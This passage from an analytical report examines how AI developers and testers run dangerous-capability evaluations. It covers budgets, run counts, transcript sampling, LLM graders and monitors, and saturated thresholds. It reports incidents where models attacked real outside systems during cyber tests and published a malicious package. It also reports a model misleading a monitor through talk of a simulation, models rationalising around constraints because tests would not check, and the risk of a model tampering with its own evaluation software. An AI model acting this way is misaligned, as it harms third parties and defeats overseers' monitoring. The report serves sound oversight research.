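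Scores also depend on whether the model is told if its answers are correct. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It would be harder to justify in a biology test, because somebody following a faulty laboratory procedure might not find out for weeks.

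Testers need a rule for when to stop spending. METR (2026) describes a common one, which is to report the score at the point where extra spending no longer raises it much. This rule doesn't work if the score keeps rising, as it did for all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 5 per cent success rate, each success costs $200. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. Stopping at the lowest point makes sense if the worry is criminals who want value for money, but less so if the attacker needs only one success and can afford to overpay.

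With long tasks, testers must also choose between running a test for longer and running it more often. According to The Decoder, METR allowed six models to spend up to $10,000 per run on one demanding optimisation task. Sixty runs of one model at that limit would cost $600,000. METR already warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some new models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

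### When the computer fails instead of the model

A model can also fail a task because the test computer ran out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official ones, and that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or processing power, whereas the official system allowed it to exceed them briefly.

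They reran the test with the same model and scaffold under six different limits. Tripling the allowance cut these errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent but did not significantly change the score, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the model could use methods that were impossible under the tighter limits. On one task, for example, some models began by installing a standard set of data tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, raising the allowance to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points.

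Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless they know the set-ups matched. Its staff also noticed, but did not formally measure, that scores varied with the time of day. For Opus 4.6, they ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times, and let tasks use up to three times the recommended resources.

Outside testers have less control because they often reach a model through another company's servers. When Epoch AI tested several such services, some returned empty or incomplete answers and others rejected requests when they were busy. Here, Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, to show how much a service can affect a score. It normally resolves nearly all such errors before publishing. In a test for a dangerous ability, a tester who didn't do this could wrongly conclude that a model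 lacks the ability because the server was overloaded.

### How many runs are enough

Models do not give the same answer every time, so a single run can mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. An apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

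The Opus 4.6 system card averages most capability results over five trials, and SWE-bench results over 25. Repeats have diminishing returns, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Going from five to 25 costs five times as much and cuts the error by a little more than half. To save money, Epoch AI used four runs instead of the usual eight to 32 when it compared services, which was reasonable for finding large differences.

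More runs also do not help when the uncertainty comes from the tasks. METR (2026) estimated that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In its reply to its critic, METR attributes such wide intervals largely to the set of tasks and concedes that having too few long ones is a "real problem". Writing new tasks is slower and more expensive than rerunning existing ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

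Whether to average the results of repeated runs depends on how the model might be used. In its tests for dangerous cyber abilities, Anthropic counted a task as solved if Opus 4.6 succeeded in any of 30 attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 79 per cent chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. The larger figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the 5 per cent average is more relevant to a customer who needs the task done today.

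Testing several snapshots multiplies the number of runs again. Anthropic counts the highest score from any snapshot, which slightly exaggerates ability because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If five equally capable snapshots each had a typical random error of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. Overestimating ability is the safer error when trying to rule out a danger. Testing only the final version would take fewer runs, but would miss any ability that an earlier snapshot showed more clearly.

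### Behaviour too rare for a small test

Repeats matter most when testers are looking for something a model does only occasionally, such as attacking a system outside the test. Suppose the model does this in 5 per cent of runs, independently each time. Testers who ran the test five times would have about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of never seeing it. They would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

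Testers who have seen no events can reverse this reasoning to work out how common the behaviour could still be. They find the rate *p* at which *n* runs would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no events, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives the exact upper limits and what they would mean for a model that people use a million times.

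| Runs with no events | 95% upper limit on the rate | Possible events in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A long cyber run costs AISI $10 on average, so the runs in the last row would cost $3 million for one behaviour in one kind of task. Repeating the test cannot, on its own, rule out rare behaviour at the scale on which people use these models.

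In the incidents of 2026, AISI found a rate of about 21 per cent for Mythos 5. Even at that rate, a tester who made only five runs would have had about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no incident. Among the old runs that Anthropic searched, the rate was about one in 23,500, so a tester would have needed roughly 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The rule also rests on assumptions that real tests often break. It applies only to conditions like those in the test, and it assumes that somebody would recognise the behaviour in the transcript. Running a 500-task test five times gives 2,500 chances to see a behaviour that can appear in any task, but only five chances to see one that a particular task provokes. Testers can often learn more by varying the tasks, or by choosing situations that make the behaviour more likely, than by repeating the same task. However, they can't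 then use the measured rate to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

### Savings that can reverse a conclusion

Cutting repeats is usually the safest of these shortcuts when a score is far from the threshold. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, Opus 4.6 made a training program 34 times faster, and the threshold was four times. No plausible number of extra runs would have changed that result. If scores vary between runs, the tester can also see that the average is uncertain. Rare behaviour is the exception, because a few runs can all miss it and give the same result, leaving no sign of the uncertainty.

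Repeated trials matter more when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic set a threshold of more than half of 45 hard SWE-bench problems, averaged over ten trials, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just below the 22.5 required. Ten complete trials cannot produce an average with two decimal places, so staff probably ran more than the rule required; 25 trials could produce this average. If the model had roughly an even chance of solving each problem, a single trial would have landed above the threshold about one time in three, and an average of 25 trials about one time in 30. The true figures are probably lower, because models solve some problems nearly always and others almost never.

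However, the gap was only 2.8 percentage points, and Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold could move scores on the full test by much more. Running the same scaffold 25 times would reduce random error but would not correct any weakness in the scaffold. This result mattered little because Anthropic already had the corresponding safeguards in place. If a test decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards, relying on one scaffold with a score so close to the threshold would be hard to defend.

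Using a single scaffold does badly on most of the four questions about shortcuts. Its failures stay hidden until somebody builds a better scaffold, possibly after the model's release. Repeated runs don't provide an independent check, and neither does an outside tester who uses the same software. Each new model may also need different tools, so a scaffold that showed last year's model at its full ability could miss much of what a new one can do. Readers can allow for the shortcut only if the developer tells them about it, as Anthropic did by publishing both kernel results.

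A fixed token budget is easier to check. If testers record when each success occurred, they can see from existing runs whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Budgets go out of date as quickly as scaffolds, but this check shows when that has happened. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for its tests on this principle, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. AISI notes that testers do not consistently report their limits, so readers of other evaluations often have less information.

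A tester with little money could therefore start with a few runs and a moderate budget, then spend the rest where the answer is still in doubt. If the score is well above the threshold and the successes are genuine, the tester can stop early, because better elicitation would only raise the score. Before anyone relies on a low score, the tester needs to check for crashes, try a second scaffold on some of the tasks, and extend the runs if successes were still arriving at the cut-off.

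## Checking transcripts and scores by sample and by machine

Nobody can read the transcript of every run in an evaluation. Two of the transcripts from Anthropic's 2026 incidents record about 1,900 and 2,100 actions, and large numbers of shorter ones also take a long time to read. After its own incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts with close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about six working years to read them.

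Testers save this effort by reading only a sample of the transcripts, letting a model grade or search the transcripts, or letting a model repair the software that produces the scores. They can also combine these methods. For example, Anthropic wrote on 31 August 2026 that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

### How much a sample can catch

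Suppose testers read a randomly chosen share *f* of the transcripts and recognise every bad run they read. Each bad run goes unread with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad runs is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. In the review Anthropic published on 30 July, *k* was 6, among 141,006 runs.

| Share read | Transcripts read | Chance of catching at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
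| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% |

Common misbehaviour is much easier to catch. UK AISI found 10 bad runs among 122, so a tester who read ten of those transcripts at random would have had about a 59 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad run. Reading 31 would have raised the chance to 95 per cent. But testers don't know beforehand whether misbehaviour will be common or rare.

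A sample that catches one bad run may also miss others. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same organisation, and each of the other two was the only run of its kind. A 10 per cent sample would have had about a 34 per cent chance of including at least one of those four, but only a 10 per cent chance of including the run that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

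These figures generously assume that testers choose runs at random and recognise every bad run they read. If testers mainly open successful runs to check for cheating, they will overlook cases like these, because the incident runs that Anthropic describes in detail appear to have ended without the model finding the flag. If testers recognise only half of the bad runs they read, a 10 per cent sample is only as good as a 5 per cent one, and the chance of catching at least one of the six falls from 47 to 26 per cent.

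### An incident missing from the list

The arithmetic also holds only if testers have a complete list of transcripts to sample from, and in July Anthropic did not have one. It meant to review every cyber evaluation run in which a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them, and the search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The set contained the fourth incident, from January, which could not have been found by reading all 141,006 transcripts because it was not among them.

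Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations outside cybersecurity and from training. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

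Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began searching 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search was needed to find them. The order matters to anyone deciding where to spend effort, because preparing files for an outsider exposed an incident that a machine search had missed. The far larger machine search that followed found no new incident of that severity.

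The large search still provides some reassurance, but it is hard to say how much. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about one time in 16. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like. Any harm that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage.

Even so, a quick and imperfect search was a sensible choice in July. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the day it started searching and began to notify the affected organisations four days later. A more thorough search would have delayed those notifications. The quick search would have been a problem only if people had treated it as final, and Anthropic did search again.

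### How well models grade transcripts

A model grader, often called an LLM judge, reads all or part of a transcript and returns a verdict, such as "task completed" or "rule broken". The main argument for using one is that it can read every transcript, which can help find far more bad runs than a more accurate person with time to read only a few. Suppose a careful person recognises 80 per cent of bad runs but can read only 1 per cent of the transcripts. Working alone, they will find fewer than 1 in 100 of the bad runs. If a grader reads everything and flags 70 per cent of the bad runs, and the same person checks what it flags, they will find about 56 in 100.

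Graders can also be accurate. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports close agreement between the grader and a human rater when the grader had notes on what a successful run should achieve and the result was the majority verdict of several attempts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 graders on 931 runs by agents operating phones. When researchers picked the grader that did best on five sets of tasks and tried it on a sixth, it was right between 86 and 95 per cent of the time. A typical mistake was relying too much on the final screenshot and missing evidence from earlier steps that the agent had succeeded.

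A good grader can be useless if testers show it too little. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk and inserted single faults into otherwise correct runs. A grader that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with four types of fault. But these faults had left the reply unchanged, so the grader saw the same text as in the fault-free versions. It flagged those just as often, which means its flags did not indicate whether a run contained one of these faults.

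When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these four types and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. Reading the whole transcript takes more work, but here skipping it had removed the entire benefit of the check.

Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent. Over 141,006 runs, that rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms alongside six real ones. Someone has to review these alarms, and after rejecting several hundred, they have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. This may help explain why Anthropic's staff dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments.

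### Why a grader's error rate goes out of date

People who know how often a grader is wrong can correct for it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what graders miss in long conversations with commercial agents, recommends using a measured miss rate to correct the reported results rather than only reporting it alongside them. This works only if the rate still applies to the results being corrected, and two papers from later that year suggest it often won't.

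Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, kept the graders the same and changed the agents. The main data came from 35 public versions of a coding agent that had each attempted the same 250 software problems. Tests run on the code had already established which attempts were correct. Three graders then judged the attempts without running the code. The more capable the agent was, the more often the graders accepted its failed work as correct, even on the same tasks. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of a second agent.

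This can mislead a developer. Suppose an old model and a new one both succeed on 60 per cent of tasks, and the grader accepts 90 per cent of the correct work from each. It also accepts 20 per cent of the old model's failed work and 30 per cent of the new model's. The old model will score 62 per cent (54 points from correct work and 8 from failed work), and the new model will score 66 per cent. The new model will appear four points better, although it succeeds no more often than the old one.

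Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on the old model makes this worse. The old model's score becomes 60 per cent, its true value, but the new model's becomes about 65.7 per cent, so the false improvement grows from four points to nearly six. In Li's coding data, this kind of correction raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because it also magnified chance variation.

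*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion mathematically. It proposes that people audit a random sample of each new agent's runs, although nobody had yet tried the procedure with live graders on real evaluations. Auditing new runs takes more work than the common alternative, having the grader rescore a fixed set of old transcripts with known correct verdicts. As Li points out, rescoring old transcripts can show that the grader has not changed, but it cannot reveal errors that only a new model's transcripts provoke.

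Li's evidence is observational and does not establish why graders accept more failed work from better agents. Randomly showing or hiding the agent's confident closing message, one suspected cause, made no measurable difference. The tasks were coding and customer service, not attempts to cause harm. If graders that look for dangerous behaviour have the same weakness, they will miss more of it as models improve, even if the graders stay the same.

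One result from Anthropic points in this direction. A monitor built on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled it. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but about half when Anthropic hid the model's written reasoning from it.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem. In the incident involving the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm. Since the reasoning concealed one incident and exposed another, a sensible compromise is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have somebody read the transcripts where the verdicts differ.

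Anthropic's investigation depended heavily on model graders, and staff could not check all of the graders' verdicts by hand. Anthropic has most confidence in results that compare conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect both sides equally. This is reasonable when the same model appears on both sides, as in its experiments with altered versions of one transcript. It is less safe for comparisons between models, because Li found that grading errors can differ from one model to another. Errors of the size Li found probably would not account for the gap of about 50 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's simulated hacking task, but they might account for a gap of five.

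### Reading the machine's answer first

Most evaluators who use a grader also have a person look at its results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this can make the person worse at the job. It discusses engineers who analyse how a robot or vehicle might hurt somebody and who increasingly start from a draft written by AI.

The AI's draft influences what engineers count as a problem, and it draws their effort towards checking the listed problems instead of looking for missing ones. Engineers who do find something new may doubt themselves because the AI did not mention it. Managers who see a draft appear within minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique's model multiplies these effects. If the first three each left an engineer with 80 per cent of the usual chance of spotting a missing problem, together they would leave about 51 per cent.

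This is mainly a theory. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the AI's work, but did not measure this. The best direct evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its ability. The consultants were not doing safety analysis, but they had a similar difficulty because they could not easily tell which tasks the AI could do well.

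Radpour (2026) argues the opposite in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, that an imperfect AI checker can be very valuable. If a laboratory researcher notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI independently notices 70 per cent, together they miss only 6 per cent. The AI would help a tired researcher who notices only half the hazards even more. These figures are illustrative, but Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent.

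Radpour's calculation depends on the grader and the reviewer working independently. If a reviewer reads only the transcripts that a grader flagged, and the grader misses 30 per cent of bad runs, the two together will miss at least 30 per cent, however skilled the reviewer is. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to an AI's wrong answers.

The two papers therefore agree more than they seem to, because both favour an AI check that leaves human judgement intact. Siddique's main remedy is for people and the AI to analyse the system separately and then combine their findings. Another is for a person to analyse it first and then ask the AI what is missing. An evaluator could do the same with little effort by reading a few transcripts and noting what looks odd before opening the model's summary.

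### A model that helped repair its own tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". It discloses that Anthropic staff used the model extensively, through the coding product Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. It also acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the systems meant to measure it.

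Anthropic does not think this was a significant risk. It believes that models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warns that as models improve and timetables stay short, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on models for other work that affects the integrity of an evaluation. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but does not specify them.

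Critics soon objected that this argument is partly circular. The search for bad goals used tests, and the model had helped repair the software that ran tests. If the model had tampered with that software, one would expect the search to find no evidence of bad goals. The same system card reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors.

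The best reply is that much of Anthropic's evidence did not depend on that software. Anthropic's first reason rests on how it trains models and on its experience with earlier ones. Outside organisations tested Opus 4.6, staff used it in their daily work, and researchers examined its internal activity as well as its answers. To tamper with the tests, the model would have had to recognise which changes mattered, make them consistently across many separate sessions and get them past the staff. Opus 4.6 also exceeded most of the thresholds on Anthropic's short AI research tasks, which would be surprising if it had rigged those tests to look weak.

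This reply makes deliberate sabotage unlikely, but later events weakened "we found no evidence" as an argument. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, the month before Anthropic published the card. The model was trying to finish its task and repeatedly tried to give up, so the incident does not show the kind of hidden goals that Anthropic meant. But it was a serious failure, and nobody had found the transcript when the card came out. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its testing before release did not warn it of misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents.

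Neither of Anthropic's reasons covers ordinary mistakes, which seem a more likely problem than sabotage. Suppose a scoring program crashes whenever an answer arrives in an unexpected format. A model asked to fix the crash might, with no bad intention, make the program count all such answers as wrong. The crashes would stop, and a tired reviewer with a deadline might not notice that the change makes the tested model look slightly less capable than it is.

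### Hollnagel on machines

In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel describes trading off efficiency against thoroughness as a human characteristic. He writes that machines cannot do this "unless it is part of their design or programming", and that even then they would follow an algorithm, whereas people use rules of thumb. This was a fair description of machines in 2009, and it suggests an attractive reason to let them do the checking, since a machine would read the second page of a pathology report as carefully as the first.

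Current models fit the description only partly. Some of their trade-offs are deliberate. Opus 4.6 has an effort setting, and in one mode it adjusts how much it reasons to suit the task. But models also learn shortcuts that nobody intended. During Mythos 5's training, Anthropic's graders flagged about 2 to 3 per cent of episodes for biased reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint and then justified getting around it. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. In about another 10 per cent, it could not work out why a test was failing and explained the failure away.

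These arguments closely resemble Hollnagel's rules of thumb, especially "It normally works". Opus 4.6 had a similar overall rate of flagged episodes during training. A model that tends to dismiss unexplained test failures is risky to use for debugging evaluation software, because such a failure may be the only sign that a score is wrong.

People also make trade-offs for the machine when they write its instructions, and these are easy to forget. Claude Code has an automatic safety check that blocks dangerous actions. When Anthropic tried it on the three main incidents, it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that one reason is an instruction not to block the hacking that a capture-the-flag exercise is supposed to involve. The instruction is sensible, because the check would otherwise keep interrupting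 legitimate work, but it also applied when the target was real.

A human reviewer might make the same allowance, then become uneasy when the target turned out to have real customers. A grader may also detect this, but its designers cannot count on it unless they have tested for it. Human reviewers also take different shortcuts, so one may read what another skips. A grader with one set of instructions can miss the same thing in all 9.2 million transcripts. Replacing tired reviewers with a grader therefore removes many scattered errors but may add a few that recur throughout the transcripts.

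### Making the shortcuts safer

Having people read a random sample is easy to defend on the four questions about shortcuts, at least for measuring common problems. The readers' mistakes are mostly unrelated to the model's, and anyone who knows the sample size can work out what the sample might have missed. But a missed incident may stay hidden for a long time, as the January one did for seven months. A sample large enough for last year's model may also be too small for a new model that misbehaves differently.

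A machine search of every transcript is better for finding rare problems, but someone needs to check what it misses. People who read only the transcripts the grader flags will find its false alarms but not its misses. They could also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed, but if bad runs were very rare, the sample would have to be very large to be likely to include one. Adding known bad transcripts to the set takes less work. A grader that catches all of 59 such transcripts probably catches at least 95 per cent of similar cases. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers could include it in tests of their own monitors. This method covers only the kinds of misconduct that somebody has already seen or imagined, and testers need to repeat it for each new model.

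Independent checking is harder when a developer uses its own models as graders. Claude models may share blind spots, and a grader that reads a model's reasoning partly relies on the model's own account of its behavior. A grader from another company would help with shared blind spots but not with the reliance on the model's account. Checking network traffic against a list of permitted addresses avoids both problems, so it complements a grader well.

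Letting a model repair test software does badly on all four questions if staff keep no record of its changes, but two simple precautions would make it much safer. Before accepting a change to the scoring software, staff could run the old and new versions on a few hundred stored transcripts whose correct scores they already know. They would then find any unexpected change in scores within minutes. They could also list which tests the model had worked on. Readers of the Opus 4.6 card learned that the model had helped with its own evaluation, but not on which tests, so they could not tell which results to check more closely.

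## Reaching a verdict when tests no longer separate safe from unsafe

A test helps a developer choose safeguards only if a different score would have led to a different choice. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability no longer met this condition because Opus 4.6 did so well on them. Anthropic had to find another way to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

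### How a rule-out test works

A rule-out test is a set of tasks that any model past a capability threshold should manage. If a model fails and the testers have drawn out its full ability, the developer can conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. For example, one of Anthropic's suites contained scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had worked on. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of these tasks would fall short of an entry-level researcher, and set the cutoff score at 0.6. A lower score would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, while a higher one would only mean that the model needed closer scrutiny.

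Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Models past the threshold fail the test 2 per cent of the time, and weaker models fail it 90 per cent of the time. If the new model fails, the developer's estimate should drop to less than 1 per cent. A few generations later, improved models that are still short of the threshold fail only 5 per cent of the time. If the developer again starts with an estimate of 20 per cent, a pass raises it to only about 20.5 per cent, so the developer learns almost nothing from the result.

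Rule-out tests tend to saturate early because developers deliberately make them fairly easy. Failing an easy task is more reassuring than failing a hard one, but models also pass easy tasks long before they become dangerous. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' time horizons on software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the longest task in a suite is four times the best model's time horizon, models will catch up in about seven months, which leaves little time to write and check a harder suite.

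These are some of Opus 4.6's results on the AI research tests:

| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 21.99 |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.83% |

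Opus 4.5 had already passed the research projects, with a score of 0.604. Anthropic concluded that the suite containing the other four tests was saturated or nearly so, and said it would stop using it. Its summary mentions the forecasting test as the only exception, although the model also fell well short on the compiler task, which Anthropic thought would take a person about 40 hours. That failure could show that the model was below the threshold only if every competent entry-level researcher would have passed, and many probably would not. Making tests harder delays saturation but also makes failure weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold.

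Developers can also change a test's threshold. In one trial, experts used a model to help plan the reconstruction of a virus, and graders counted the critical errors in their plans. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 errors out of a possible 18 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be considerably more helpful to reach it. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 errors, so the verdict would have been the same under either threshold. But the Opus 4.5 group had averaged 5.6, close to the old threshold. Anthropic may well be right that the new threshold better reflects what would stop an attacker, but such changes are easier to trust when no model is close to the threshold.

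### Asking sixteen employees

With most of the tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to judge Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research. It asked them whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought so.

That was the count after follow-up. Initially, eleven respondents called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It also acknowledged that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. That is consistent with the headline result, because such scaffolding might take longer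 than three months to build. But it means the verdict depended partly on a guess about how quickly Anthropic's tools would improve, and an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's best result on the kernel test.

There is a good case for asking staff, because Anthropic's automated tests mostly covered work that would take a person hours, whereas a researcher's job consists of projects that last for weeks and instructions that leave a lot unsaid. People who had used the model for real work reported that it struggled to manage a week-long task by itself, revise a plan when new information arrived, and weigh the organisation's priorities, all weaknesses that a short test would miss. Anthropic also included people from general research and infrastructure roles, since the keenest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Its early study of how staff used the model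 for coding supported these reports, finding many real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

The respondents could answer some parts of the question better than others. Staff who give a model work every day soon find out what it gets wrong, and Kahneman and Klein think this kind of feedback produces reliable intuition. They get much less practice at predicting what a model could do with tools that nobody has built yet.

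METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey closely because Anthropic used it again in the February Risk Report. The most serious problem was that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40 per cent chance, the result would still have been that none of them expected it, even though 40 per cent is far too high to rule something out. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people give any percentage.

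The framing may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safeguard level at stake, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs to the decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the title and introduction a minor problem, and Anthropic's researchers would probably have guessed the survey's purpose without them.

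Anthropic had a reason to contact the five people who gave higher answers, since several had contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with help. But because it followed up only with those five, it could correct only answers that were too high. If one answer in five had been a misreading, about two of the 11 reassuring answers would also have been wrong, and nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

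One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as a no. METR (2026) objected in its original review, and preferred to say that 15 people had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not directly answered. METR left the objection out of its updated review only because it expected Anthropic to correct the count.

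Even a perfectly worded survey of 16 people would leave a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had said no, up to 17 per cent of its technical staff could still have disagreed (at 95 per cent confidence). With the five initial answers, the plausible range is 11 to 59 per cent. More respondents would narrow these ranges but not remove a shared bias. All 16 worked for the company whose product they were judging, and probably knew the same scaffolds and had heard the same opinions from colleagues. METR's experiments on developers' productivity had also made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

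METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the Risk Report. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. The evidence from public use came after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model, and if the survey had been wrong, the public would have been exposed to the risk before the error was found.

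### Preparing the safeguards anyway

Anthropic described its verdict as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It therefore took the added precaution of a sabotage risk report, which did not depend on the survey. Such a report examines how a model pursuing its own goals might undermine the company or its users, and how existing safeguards would prevent this. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a report for every later frontier model that was more capable, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" to comply with its policy.

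This was a sensible way to deal with a saturated test. Under the policy at the time, crossing the threshold would have required a particular standard of security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard, and the sabotage report provided the written case, so an incorrect verdict would have made less difference to what Anthropic did.

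The report was a limited precaution. Anthropic published it on 10 February, shortly after the model's release, so outsiders could not examine it before then. A report also does not stop a model from doing anything, and its value depends on the evidence in it. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

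This method also works only when the extra safeguard is affordable. A developer can write a report about every new model, but would be less willing to adopt security against foreign governments for every model that might need it. When safeguards are expensive, somebody still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Comparing a new model with an earlier one

Developers can also save effort by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. Anthropic's policy requires a new public risk analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance its capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. On automated research, it placed Opus 4.8 between Opus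 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so its most recent Risk Report still applied.

If the assessment of the earlier model was sound, and the new model is weaker in every way that matters and faces the same conditions, repeating the whole analysis would probably add little. Comparing the two models also avoids the hardest part of a rule-out, which is judging how far a model is from a threshold. Testers need only decide which model is stronger, and they can do this even when both have passed the threshold's official test, as long as the models score differently on some harder test. If both score close to 100 per cent on every test, finding no difference may only mean that the tests are too easy.

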